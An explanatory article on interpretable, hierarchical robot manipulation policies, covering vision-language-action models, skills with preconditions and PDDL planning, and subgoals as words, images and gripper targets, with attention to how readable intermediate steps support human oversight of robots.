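# Interpretable robot policies for long manipulation tasks and human oversight

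## Why multi-step robot tasks call for steps a person can read

A robot policy is the function that maps a robot's observations to its actions. In manipulation, the branch of robotics that deals with grasping, moving and using objects, the policy is now usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes manipulation as a chain in which the robot perceives its surroundings, plans the task, generates actions and controls its hands or grippers to change something in the physical world. An end-to-end policy covers most of that chain in one computation, from camera image to motion, with no intermediate step that a person can read. An interpretable policy includes such a step, which might be the name of the next skill, a picture of the state the robot should bring about, or a list of facts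 about the scene.

The main reason to have steps a person can read is human oversight, a person's ability to follow what a robot is doing, find out why it errs, and correct or stop it in time. The need is small for a single grasp, because anyone can watch the gripper and see where it is heading. Tasks with many steps are harder to follow. In a modest example, *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a real robot arm the task of heating bread in a microwave as seven steps: open the microwave, move the bread inside, close the door, set the switch, open the door again, move the bread to a plate, and close the door.

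### From an instruction to a motion

For the bread task, an observation is one or more camera images and the current positions of the robot's joints. An action is a command to the motors, such as a target position for each joint. Most engineers now use imitation learning rather than trying to write the function from observations to actions by hand. A person steers the robot through the task many times by remote control while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the network until its commands match the person's. The simplest version, which fits the recordings by ordinary supervised learning, is called behavioural cloning.

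A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built from a vision-language model (VLM), a network that takes images and text and outputs text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains VLAs using RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a prompt asking what action the robot should take to carry out an instruction. It replied with a short string of numbers specifying the gripper's target position, angle, and opening width. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated, dozens of times for one simple task. To teach RT-2 to produce these numbers, Google had people teleoperate 13 robots through more than 130,000 demonstrations over 17 months.

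PaLM-E, the predecessor of RT-2, wrote commands in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a second, smaller model on the robot turned them into motion. The RT-2 team removed the smaller model and trained the large one to control the robot directly, which also removed the English commands that a person could read.

Later VLAs usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, in one go. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the standard training rule. Write o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction in words and a for the action chunk. Training looks for the network settings that make the demonstrated chunks as probable as possible, which means maximising the average of

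log π(a | o, ℓ)

over all the recorded data. Robots often execute only the first part of a chunk before predicting the next, as Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, note. Chunks are short. Ping, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DexArena*, a simulated benchmark for robot hands, used chunks of 30 commands with demonstrations at 20 commands a second, so that each covers about a second and a half. Seven steps with a microwave take a long run of these, and nothing in the numbers marks where one step ends and the next begins.

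### Why long tasks fail

Suppose a robot completes each step with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of completing all n steps is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 70% for the seven steps of the bread task, 60% for ten steps, and 36% for twenty. To finish ten steps 95% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at each one about 99.5% of the time.

Real policies tend to do worse than this. *LADDER* (2026) is a benchmark, mostly in simulation, in which robots put one to ten objects in their places while the setting and object sizes stay the same. Given the whole instruction at once, a VLA succeeded in 85.4% of episodes with one object, 26.9% with two and none with five. If errors were independent, success would have been about 73% with two objects and 45% with five. Some of that gap has little to do with accumulated errors, because the policy had learned from single-object demonstrations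 and instructions naming two objects were unfamiliar. When a VLM split the instruction, gave the policy one object at a time and checked each result, success was 80.2% with one object and 58.4% with two, close to the 64% predicted for independent errors. With five objects it was 8.3%, compared with a predicted 33%. These comparisons are rough because the mix of scenes changes with task length, but the shortfall at five objects is large.

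*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a simulated mobile robot in a kitchen. Its success rate was 80% on single skills and 19% on tasks that required 2 to 15 skills in sequence. The system already had a separate planner, so dividing a task into steps is not enough to prevent the drop.

One source of dependence is the motion itself. A policy learned by imitation makes small errors, which carry the robot into positions that no demonstration covered, and there its errors grow. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation of this "compounding error" back to Pomerleau's work in 1988. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy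 that learns only from recorded demonstrations has an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of time steps, than its error on the recordings. This holds even where the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. It is a worst-case result, and the same work suggests two ways to avoid it. One is to collect demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations. The other is to use action chunks, which in their simulations made the robot drift less than using one action at a time.

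Steps also depend on each other, because each action changes the scene for the next. Wang and colleagues observed early actions invalidating later decisions this way. The clearest figures come from software rather than robots. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), AI agents doing software engineering took a wrong step 40.4% of the time after another wrong step, and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. Hard tasks produce clusters of errors anyway, so the ratio overstates how much one mistake causes the next, but it does show that errors at different steps are not independent.

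Different moments of a task can also look the same. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes some failures of end-to-end policies to their inability to tell such moments apart reliably without an explicit record of progress. In the bread task, the robot should close the door after the second step and take the bread out after the fifth, but a single image cannot show which action comes next because the door is open and the bread is inside both times.

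A robot's failure may come long after the mistake that caused it. If a robot closes the microwave while the bread is still on the counter, it may then set the switch, wait, and open the door flawlessly. Nothing visibly goes wrong until the gripper reaches in for the bread. The video then shows a failed grasp, although the mistake was closing the door too early. Wen and colleagues cite such delayed failures as a reason to want to see how a robot picks its next skill. Wang and colleagues trace each failed run back to the earliest error that the robot never repaired. A success rate doesn't show where a run went wrong. In *X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, one policy completed under 5% of its tasks but had a progress score of 34, because many runs went well until a late stage that needed precision.

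If a display had shown "close the microwave" while the bread was still on the counter, a supervisor could have objected before the door shut.

### Splitting the policy in two

The usual way to obtain such a display is to divide the policy. A high-level policy chooses an intermediate variable, z, from the observation and the overall instruction. A low-level policy then produces motion from the observation and z. In the bread task ℓ might be "heat the bread" and z "close the microwave". In symbols:

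P(a, z | o, ℓ) = High(z | o, ℓ) × Low(a | o, z)

Black and colleagues built π0.5 in this form. Its z is a phrase such as "pick up the plate", and one network computes both factors, whereas many other systems use two networks.

*Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a set of Stanford course slides, describes how such a system runs. The high-level policy picks a z based on an observation. The low-level policy then issues actions, each based on a fresh observation, while z stays fixed. Eventually control returns to the high-level policy, which picks the next z. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) use the term "termination condition" for the rule that determines when this happens. The two levels run at different speeds because a large VLM is too slow and compute-intensive to run for every motor command.

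Hu and colleagues also write down what the whole system does when nobody looks at z. Leaving aside the memory of past images that they include, it is a sum over every z that the high-level policy might have chosen:

P(a | o, ℓ) = Σ High(z | o, ℓ) × Low(a | o, z)

Like an end-to-end policy, the left-hand side takes in an image and an instruction and outputs motion. An observer who sees only the robot's movements may be unable to tell the two designs apart. Splitting the policy into two levels also doesn't guarantee that z is readable. If engineers let z be an arbitrary string of numbers and train both levels together, the result is a flat policy, which is the Stanford slides' term for an end-to-end one. The slides also describe a design in which one policy writes out z and the action together, as a language model writes out its reasoning before an answer. This design can use the same training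 labels but may be too slow for a robot that needs 50 commands a second. According to the slides, there is "[n]o conclusive empirical comparison (yet)" to show which design works best.

The low-level factor in the first equation does not include the instruction ℓ, so in π0.5 the instruction can reach the motors only through the words of the subtask. Other designs relax this restriction. For example, π0.7 gives the low-level policy the overall task as well as the subtask. The observation o appears in both factors, so the image can also shape the motion without passing through z. For instance, a robot might be standing in front of an open microwave with bread in its gripper. If the bread went inside next in every demonstration that looked like this, the low-level policy may put it inside regardless of z.

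Oversight was not the main motive for most of these designs. The Stanford slides list four possible benefits of a hierarchy: labels that show how to get through a task, shared learning between similar subtasks, better exploration in reinforcement learning, and the ability to run the levels at different speeds. They do not list legibility. In many robots, z consists of words because VLMs output words, and its usefulness to a human supervisor is a by-product that the designers may never have checked.

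### What a readable step has to do

People who call an intermediate step "interpretable" may mean that a person can understand it, that it predicts what the robot will do next, or that changing it changes the robot's behaviour to match.

A step can have some of these properties without the others. A vector of 512 numbers can completely determine the motion, yet no one can understand it. A caption from a separate model that watches the same camera can be clear and usually right about the next movement, but editing it would do nothing because the robot's controller doesn't use it. A phrase like "deal with the bread" is clear enough, and may even make the robot move, but it doesn't specify whether the gripper is about to put the bread in or take it out.

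Prediction and control are the pair most often confused, because they look the same while the robot is working normally. A test for control holds the observation fixed, replaces z with another value z′, and compares Low(a | o, z) with Low(a | o, z′). If the two agree for every z′, z has no effect on the motion, however well it has matched the motion so far. A displayed step is faithful if it reflects the process that produces the action, so a step that fails this test is not faithful.

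The third property also depends on what the low-level policy has learned to do. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that a VLM's reasoning is wasted if the low-level policy cannot carry it out. For example, working out exactly where to grasp an object helps only if the low-level policy responds to commands that specify a location. Similarly, when Hu and colleagues compared three low-level policies under the same kind of planner, the one with extra training in the test environment did worst, probably because that training had weakened its ability to follow instructions.

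### The argument in four premises

The case for building robots around readable steps can now take the form of an argument.

1. The intermediate step is readable: a person who supervises the robot can understand it.
2. The step governs the motion.
3. A person can use the step to detect, locate and correct errors in time.
4. The cost in performance is acceptable.

If all four conditions hold for a given robot and task, the robot should have readable steps, because they improve human oversight enough to justify their drawbacks.

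The first premise depends on who is reading and when. An engineer with an afternoon to study a recording can read far more than an operator who glances at a screen between other duties. The second premise covers both prediction and control. If it is false, the problem is hard to notice, because the display and the robot's motion respond to the same image and will agree most of the time.

The third premise concerns people as much as machines, because the supervisor has to detect, locate and correct an error before it does damage. In the bread task, detecting the error means noticing that "close the microwave" is wrong while the bread is on the counter. Locating it means finding out whether the robot mistook the bread for being inside, registered the scene correctly but chose the wrong step, or chose the right step but carried out the motion badly. Correcting it means changing z, changing a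 fact on which z depends, or taking over the arm. The time available may be half a second for a glass near the edge of a table, or unlimited for a cold slice of bread.

Testing the fourth premise requires comparing a policy that has readable steps with the best end-to-end policy that could be trained using the same data and computing power. The readable policy may fail more tasks, move more slowly or require people to label demonstrations. How much of this is acceptable depends on what the robot handles and who stands nearby.

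The case for readable steps can survive a partial failure. If z predicts the robot's motion but does not control it, a supervisor can still see trouble coming and stop the robot, but rewriting the step will have no effect. If z controls the motion but predicts it only loosely, the supervisor can steer the robot but gets poor warning of trouble. An engineer who doubts the second or fourth premise could instead leave the end-to-end policy unchanged and add a monitor, a program that watches the robot and raises an alarm when failure is present or likely. An alarm alone leaves the person to work back through the video for the cause, which a named step is supposed to make unnecessary.

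## Skills: reusable behaviours and the conditions for using them

The bread task has seven steps, but the robot needs only four skills if "move" takes a destination. It opens the microwave twice, closes it twice, and moves the bread twice, to a different place each time. To reuse a skill, a robot needs to know when the skill may start and when it is over.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, supplied the usual definition. They called such a behaviour an option, and their examples include picking up an object and going to lunch. An option o has three parts:

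o = (I, π, β)

The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. While the option is running, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The termination function β(s) is the probability that the option stops when it reaches state s. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a single motor command is an option that lasts one step.

For "open the microwave", the initiation set I might contain every state in which the door is shut, the gripper is empty and the handle is within reach. The policy π reaches for the handle, grips it and pulls. β is 0 until the door is open far enough for the bread to pass, then 1. A more general version lets π and β depend on everything that has happened since the option began, which allows a time limit after which the robot stops trying to open a stuck door.

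In the two-level policy of the previous section, with z fixed at "open the microwave", Low(a | o, z) corresponds to π and the termination condition corresponds to β, but nothing corresponds to I. A VLA given the instruction "close the microwave" will output motor commands whether or not the door is open, so another part of the system has to decide whether the skill makes sense now. It has to decide from camera images, because a robot never observes the state s directly.

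A skill also differs from a subtask and a subgoal. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) distinguishes a task, which someone outside the robot sets, from a skill, which is the robot's own capability. The third and seventh steps of the bread task are separate subtasks, but the robot carries out both with the same skill, "close the microwave". The subgoal in both cases is a state, "door closed", which a person could also bring about by pushing the door shut.

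Some recent work uses "skill" differently. In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a skill is a text file of advice that a model loads when the file's description fits the task. Such a file has no initiation set and cannot move the robot by itself.

### Preconditions, effects and a plan

Nobody can list every state in I, so planners describe it with facts. A skill's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it starts, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. In PDDL, putting the bread in the microwave could look like this:

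```
(:action put-bread-in
  :precondition (and (door-open) (bread-on-counter))
  :effect (and (bread-inside) (not (bread-on-counter))))
```

A simplified bread task needs five such actions. "Move the bread" is split into two actions here, and setting the switch includes waiting while the bread heats.

| Action | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | door closed | door open |
| Put bread in | door open, bread on counter | bread inside |
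| Close door | door open | door closed |
| Set switch | door closed, bread inside | bread hot |
| Take bread out | door open, bread inside | bread on plate |

At the start, the door is closed and the cold bread is on the counter. The goal is hot bread on the plate and a closed door. A solver can find the plan by breadth-first search, which tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on until one reaches the goal.

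Only "open door" is possible at the start, because every other action has an unmet precondition. The solver can then close the door, which returns it to the start, or put the bread in. With the bread inside and the door open, it can close the door or take the bread out. Taking it out leaves cold bread on the plate, which is a dead end because no action moves bread off the plate. Closing the door makes the switch available, and three more actions after the switch reach the goal. The search visits ten states and finds the same seven steps as before, without being given their order. If the goal had not included "door closed", the plan would have stopped after six steps with the microwave open.

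Preconditions only partly protect against the mistake from the previous section, in which the robot shuts the microwave while the bread is still on the counter. "Close door" requires only an open door, so the robot can close it too early without violating a precondition. The next skill, "set switch", requires the bread to be inside. The robot would stop before running the microwave empty if it checked this condition, but not if it assumed that every skill had achieved its listed effects. The check is also awkward because a camera can't see through the closed door, so the robot would have to look inside beforehand and remember the result.

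*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports, from research on game-playing AI, that a skill written as code shows its prerequisite checks, while a learned policy handles variation in appearance and movement without a list of cases. Most manipulation skills are now learned, so a person or a language model usually has to describe their preconditions separately. These descriptions may be wrong, and the network does not enforce them.

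### Atomic Policy: a solver on top of learned skills

*Atomic Policy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a solver of this kind with learned motion. Engineers first hand-write a PDDL domain of at most five actions for each family of tasks. The robot then works in a loop.

1. A VLM receives the domain, the instruction and the current camera image. It outputs the facts that hold in the scene and the facts that the instruction requires.
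2. A breadth-first solver returns the shortest sequence of skills from one to the other. For "Put the blue cube in the drawer and close it", with the drawer shut, the sequence is to grasp the handle, open the drawer, pick up the cube, place it in the drawer, grasp the handle again and close the drawer.
3. The system tells a low-level policy what to do for the current skill. Depending on the policy, this is a point in the image marking the target, a short phrase such as "grasp the blue cube and lift it", or both. The policy generates the motion in action chunks.
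4. At regular intervals a VLM compares new images and the gripper opening with a checklist for that skill. It returns "done", "not done" or "replan", with a one-sentence justification.
5. A "replan" verdict or a timeout sends the system back to the first step. If the drawer is already open by then, the new plan leaves out the opening.

A supervisor could read the estimated facts, the plan, the current skill and the checker's result, and compare each with the scene. In the bread task, the scene looks the same before and after heating, so a robot that replans from the current image alone might still heat the bread twice or serve it cold.

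In simulation, the best versions of Atomic Policy put the right cube in the drawer and closed it in 64.0% of episodes, compared with 40.0% for the best end-to-end policy, a fully fine-tuned π0.5. When Zhang and colleagues switched off replanning, success fell to 17.8%. Switching it off had a much smaller effect in a task where a disc pushes five blocks to their targets, lowering success from 78.7% to 64.4%. A failed push doesn't move the other blocks, but a half-open drawer disrupts every later step.

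The same planning loop did not help every low-level policy. When π0.5 received its instructions as phrases, its success rate rose from 1.0% to 26.0% in the block task but fell from 40.0% to 16.3% in the drawer task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that π0.5 had trouble following single-step prompts that did not mark the target with a point.

They also ran three tasks on a real Franka arm, with ten trials per method in familiar conditions and ten in changed ones. In the most demanding task, the robot read a word from a whiteboard and placed letter blocks in numbered slots to spell it. When the word changed, two end-to-end policies completed no steps correctly and often spelled the word from their training. Under Atomic Policy, the same two networks completed 72.5% and 60.0% of the steps, but finished the whole word in only three and four of ten trials, respectively. In another task, the robot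 searched two drawers for an unfamiliar object. End-to-end π0.5 succeeded in eight of ten trials and its Atomic Policy version in five.

The kinds of failure changed too. On the spelling task, 36 of the 39 failed end-to-end trials involved a wrong letter, order or position. With Atomic Policy, 25 of the 31 failed trials involved grasping or placing a block badly. This is some of the better evidence that explicit skills help with choosing and ordering actions, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because Atomic Policy also had training data labelled by skill and a checker that allowed retries.

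A further comparison used no learned skills. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, which had no robot training, used camera images to output small gripper movements directly. It beat Atomic Policy at pushing blocks, 98.0% to 86.3%. In the drawer task, it succeeded in 52.0% of 50 episodes, compared with 60.0% for Atomic Policy, a difference of four episodes. Learned skills still seem to help where timing and contact matter, but only by a small margin.

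### Stricter checks, or none

Atomic Policy relies on a solver to respect the preconditions. In *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM instead proposes one skill at a time, and the program that runs the robot checks each proposal. Each skill has a contract that lists its inputs and outputs by type, its prerequisites, the operation, the resulting update to the robot's records, and the failure conditions. If a call lacks an input or a prerequisite, the program blocks it and logs the reason.

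Skills in this system include looking at the scene, making a plan and checking a result, as well as moving the arm. Many of their prerequisites concern the robot's information rather than the state of the kitchen. For example, the program rejects an action chunk that the policy computed for an earlier image or a previous subtask. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) is closer to PDDL, in that a command such as pick(object=mug) declares its preconditions and expected effects.

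Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 for each of 50 simulated two-armed tasks and tested their system on 100 episodes per task. Average success was 86.2%. It fell to 48.2% when the robot ran a fixed number of action chunks per subtask without checking the outcome, and to 34.4% when the policy received the whole instruction instead of the current subtask. The second comparison probably overstates the value of subtasks, because the policies had trained on subtask instructions. When the robot received subtasks but ran only one action chunk for each, success was 19.5%, so giving it the right subtask helped little if it couldn't keep working on it.

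None of these variants switched off the prerequisite checks, so the experiment supports checking results afterwards but does not show how much the contracts themselves contribute. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a wrong subgoal can meet every formal requirement and still send the robot to the wrong physical state. Contracts also cannot make up for a lack of dexterity. The full system opened a microwave in 49% of episodes, whereas ACT, an older policy, did so in 86% in the benchmark's own tests.

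*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives the language model almost complete freedom. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, has five skills: navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, and pick from a drawer. Astra calls these directly, with no VLA in between. Each call specifies a target, such as an object in the camera image or a point in space, and returns a result that Astra can use to choose the next call. The robot first explores the room and stores views of it, so that Astra can send it to things out of sight.

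Huh and colleagues demonstrated a robot in a kitchen it had not seen before, without training any new policy for that kitchen. The robot gathered coffee bags on the island and threw out spoiled cartons. In another demonstration, a person asked for their medicine, and the robot used its stored views to find the right drawer, opened it and handed the medicine over. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate how reliable the system is.

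HomeBody's calls, such as "open drawer", are as easy to read as a PDDL plan. But with a solver, a supervisor can also find out exactly why the robot is opening the drawer now: a later skill has "drawer open" among its preconditions, and the estimated facts have the drawer closed. In HomeBody, the reason lies somewhere in Astra's computation, and any explanation Astra writes is a claim that needs testing. The drawback of a solver is that somebody must write the domain for each family of tasks. Other systems replace the solver with a decision tree, which a computer can learn from demonstrations.

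### When one skill spoils the next

Suppose the robot puts the bread in the microwave but leaves it sticking out over the front edge. The skill has succeeded, and "bread inside" may well pass the check, but the door will not close. In terms of options, the skill has ended in a state outside the next skill's initiation set. Skill chaining is the problem of making each skill end in a state from which the next can start.

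*Agent Priors-Guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines two sets of situations for each learned policy. W contains the starting situations from which the policy succeeds with at least some chosen probability, and A contains those in which it should work according to its description. A sequence is reliable if every skill starts inside its own W, but a planner can only check A. The planner will call skills that fail where A extends beyond W, and pass up skills that would have worked where A is much smaller than W. For example, using "door open" as the only precondition for closing the microwave makes A too large.

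One remedy is to add a fact, such as "bread clear of the door", to the effects of one skill and the preconditions of the next. This works for problems somebody has thought of. Another is to enlarge W through training. When Jiang and colleagues cut demonstrations into skills, they let neighbouring segments overlap, so each policy also learned from the end of the previous skill.

A planner can also replace yes-or-no preconditions with estimated chances of success. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, treats the coordination of skills as a search for the sequence most likely to succeed. Each skill has a Q-function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out if the robot starts the skill in state s with parameters a, such as where to put the bread. If Q is trained to predict success, its value can serve as a probability. The score of a sequence of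 n skills is then

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Qₙ(sₙ, aₙ)

where s₂ is the predicted state after the first skill, s₃ the predicted state after the second, and so on. The planner looks for the parameters that maximise the whole product.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that dropping the bread just inside the microwave succeeds 99% of the time but leaves only a 60% chance of closing the door. Pushing it to the back succeeds 90% of the time, and then the door closes 95% of the time. A planner that chose the best option for each skill separately would drop the bread at the front. But both steps succeed 59% of the time with the bread at the front and 86% with it at the back, so a planner that scores the whole sequence would push it to the back.

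Each factor in this calculation is the chance that a skill succeeds given the state the earlier skills left behind, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent, unlike the 0.95ⁿ in the previous section. The product is correct if the states and estimates are correct. However, the planner predicts the states with a model whose errors grow along the sequence, and a Q-function can greatly overestimate the chance of success in a situation unlike its training data. Agia's planner for tasks described in words includes a detector for unfamiliar situations.

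The scores could also help a supervisor. If a display gave "close the microwave" a 60% chance of success, the supervisor could see the weak step before the robot reached it. But the score wouldn't show the cause, such as bread blocking the door.

### One name, several behaviours

A skill name like "grasp the peg" doesn't determine how the robot will move. Jiang and colleagues studied this in simulation by training several policies for each skill, using different assumptions about what the motion depends on. One grasping policy might express its movements relative to the object, and another relative to the room. The two may behave alike in the demonstrated scenes, but when the object is somewhere new, the first is more likely to follow it.

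A language model chose among these policies using notes on each one's assumptions, its training range, when it could take over from another skill, and its test results. On five long tasks with objects in unfamiliar places, the system succeeded 50% of the time. When the researchers hid the notes and left only the skill names, anonymous policy labels and the format of the calls, success fell to 20%, though the same policies were available. For new combinations of skills, success fell from 8 out of 16 to 2 out of 16.

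The samples are small, but the skills themselves are unlikely to explain the fall from 50% to 20%. The planner did much worse with names alone, and a person who sees only "grasp the peg" on a screen is missing the same information. The person may be able to follow the task without it, but will need it to predict whether the grasp will work after someone has moved the peg.

The notes sometimes helped in ways their writer had not foreseen. One policy's notes described returning an empty container after pouring and recorded that the policy ignored the contents. From this, the language model correctly inferred that the policy could also return a full container. On a peg-insertion task, however, the notes' test results from the demonstrated starting positions led the model to avoid a policy that would have worked, and success dropped from 8 out of 8 to 1 out of 8.

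### Skills that nobody named

The skills described so far have names because people or language models chose them in advance. A computer can also find skills by looking for patterns in demonstrations, but there may be no word for them.

*AutoCGP* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to assign each moment of an unlabelled demonstration to one of a fixed number of learned vectors. A new skill begins wherever the assignment changes. Several training objectives push these boundaries towards useful places. One is that the current state and the vector together should be enough to predict the segment's final state. The network relies mainly on the robot's own joint readings, since similar movements recur across tasks even when the scenes look different. Once the network has labelled the demonstrations, a high-level policy learns to choose a vector based on the current observation, and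 a low-level policy learns to turn the observation and the vector into motion.

The result has the same two-level form as π0.5, but with a number in place of the phrase, and a supervisor learns nothing from seeing "skill 14" on a display. An engineer could watch every segment with that number and write a caption, perhaps "approach from above". The caption might fit most of the segments but miss what they share with the others, because the network grouped them by patterns in the movement, which don't have to match English verbs. Zhou and colleagues see this as an advantage, because human labels can divide a task in ways that don't suit the robot's body.

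A middle course is to have a language model make up names for movements that lack them. *Agentic World Action Models* (2026) describes libraries of 23 skills for a robot dataset and 27 for videos of people. Each skill is a short program with a one-line definition. One of them, "alternating_smoothing_pats", presses fabric flat with one arm and then the other. Another, "brace_and_push_in", grips a part low to keep it aligned, then high to push it all the way in. The names are odd, and someone who has never read the definitions would have to guess what they mean, but a person can learn them and use the definitions to check whether the robot is doing what its display shows.

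## Subgoals given as words, images and positions

A supervisor can work out from the skill name "put the bread in" which behaviour comes next, but not where in the microwave the bread should end up or how the gripper should hold it. A subgoal can supply some of this detail because it describes the state the robot should bring about. Low-level policies receive subgoals in three main forms. The most common is words, usually a command such as "put the bread in the microwave". A reader infers the intended state from the command. An image subgoal is a picture of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds from now. A position subgoal is a target for the gripper, such as the coordinates its fingertips should reach above the turntable.

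A subgoal written as a sentence names the objects and the purpose, but many different movements could fit it. An image shows the layout and the grip, but not what a camera can't see, such as whether bread is hot. It also includes incidental details, so if the plate in the image has turned slightly, an onlooker can't tell whether the robot is supposed to turn it. A target position for the gripper is exact but doesn't show the purpose of the movement. For example, a target on a microwave's door handle could mean that the robot is about to open the door or close it.

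### How π0.7 combines words and pictures

The company Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. Ai and colleagues describe three networks that run side by side:

1. A high-level policy outputs the current subtask in words, such as "push the open button on the microwave". A person can supply this text instead.
2. An image model with 14 billion parameters receives the subtask and the current camera images. It draws what the front camera and the wrist cameras should show when the subtask is complete.
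3. A VLA with about 5 billion parameters receives the camera images, the joint positions, the overall task, the subtask and the drawn pictures, and outputs motion. Most of it is a 4-billion-parameter VLM from Google's Gemma 3 family. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", generates the commands.

The front view mostly shows what should happen to the objects, and the wrist views show what the gripper should be doing. Each action chunk has 50 commands, which is one second of motion on most of the robots. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 commands and then starts a new chunk.

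The image model redraws the pictures when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't changed. Drawing takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors. The arm keeps moving during that time, and the VLA uses the latest words and pictures available. So for about a second after each change of subtask, the robot may be acting on new words and an old picture. A supervisor who saw "close the microwave" next to a picture of bread going in would find it hard to tell this normal delay from a fault.

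Ai and colleagues made the image model by further training BAGEL, a general model for generating and editing images, on robot recordings and videos of people. Annotators had cut these into labelled segments. For each moment in a segment, the target image was the segment's last frame. The quality of the labels, and especially of the cuts, strongly affected the quality of the generated images.

### Why training leaves parts of the prompt out

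The VLA's prompt also specifies how well the robot should perform, using an episode length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and a flag for mistakes. These let Ai and colleagues train on clumsy and failed episodes without teaching the robot to be clumsy. When they run the robot, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes.

During training, they removed parts of the prompt at random. Only 25% of examples included subgoal pictures, and 30% of those lacked the subtask text, so in 7.5% of all examples the pictures replaced the text. They removed all the performance ratings from 15% of examples. One purpose of training on many combinations was to let the network run with or without pictures, since there may be no time or hardware to generate them.

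The pictures needed a stricter limit than the ratings because they made the training problem much easier. Ai and colleagues say that with a subgoal picture, predicting the action becomes essentially an "inverse dynamics" problem. Forward dynamics asks what state will follow if the robot takes a given action. Inverse dynamics asks which action leads from one given state to another:

action = f(current image, future image)

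Suppose the current picture shows the gripper to the left of the microwave handle and the subgoal picture shows it closed around the handle. The network then has to work out a movement from the first position to the second. With only the words "open the microwave", it also has to identify the handle and choose a grip. The network learned much faster with pictures, so Ai and colleagues included them in only a quarter of the examples. A network that always had the picture would presumably have learned little about acting on words.

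If this description is right, the image model, rather than the VLA, makes many of the choices that a supervisor cares about, and a person can see those choices in its images. The description fits best when the image shows the near future. In training, three quarters of the real subgoal frames came from the next four seconds and the rest from the end of the segment. When the robot is running, the image model always predicts the end of the subtask, which may be further ahead.

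### Following instructions with and without pictures

Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with and without generated pictures on several kinds of instruction. In one test, the robot rearranged objects on an office desk. For ordinary instructions, such as "pick up the spoon", π0.7 and its predecessors all did well without pictures. For unusual ones, such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", π0.7 did better than its predecessors, and adding pictures improved it further. Ai and colleagues attribute this further improvement to knowledge the image model had acquired from web data. A picture of the gripper holding a spoon could also help a supervisor, because it shows how the system has interpreted the phrase before the arm reaches the spoon.

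In a harder test, Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to move food from a microwave to a fridge. The training data contained many episodes in which a robot moved food from a fridge to a microwave, but the team had collected none in the other direction. The subgoal images were "critical for success" in this test. In a similar task, putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, π0.7 could overcome the pattern in its training data with words alone.

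The fridge result comes close to the test for control in the first section, which holds the observation fixed and changes z. The scene and the instruction were the same in both conditions, and adding a picture changed the robot's behavior. The result also shows a weakness of words, since the sentence on a display can be correct and part of the policy's input but still have too little influence to overcome what the robot usually does in that scene.

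Pictures made little difference on short, unfamiliar tasks such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping headphones with a cloth. They helped again when π0.7 folded shirts on a heavy two-armed robot that had no folding demonstrations. With pictures, it succeeded in 80% of trials, about the same as ten experienced operators trying the task on that robot for the first time. Pictures seem to help most when the words don't specify a detail, such as which object to take or how a different pair of arms should grasp a sleeve.

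### Targets for the gripper

*GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) specified a grasp more directly than a picture of the whole scene does. It gave the low-level policy only the place where the gripper should be at the end of the current phase, represented by four points in space: the base of the gripper, its two fingertips and the centre of the grasp. In the robot demonstrations, a phase ended whenever the gripper opened or closed, so a computer could find most of the boundaries without human labels.

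The high-level policy receives images with depth from two cameras and divides each image into patches. Every patch i proposes a target by adding learned offsets δᵢ to its own position pᵢ, and gives the proposal a weight wᵢ. Training adjusts the network to maximise

log Σ wᵢ N(e; pᵢ + δᵢ, σ²)

where e is the gripper's actual position at the end of the phase in the demonstration, and N is a bell curve centred on the patch's proposal. The sum allows for several good answers, such as grasping a mug by either side. In use, the program draws one proposal at random according to the weights.

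The low-level policy works from images, so GHOST converts the target into images too. It projects three points of the target into each camera view and makes a heatmap for each point, in which the value at pixel x is

H(x) = √(‖x − p‖ / d)

Here p is the projected point and d is the image's diagonal length. The value is 0 at the target and rises with distance. The low-level policy generates 16 commands, the robot executes 8 of them in about half a second, and the high-level policy then predicts a new target. Only the high-level policy receives the instruction in words, so it can affect the motors only through the target.

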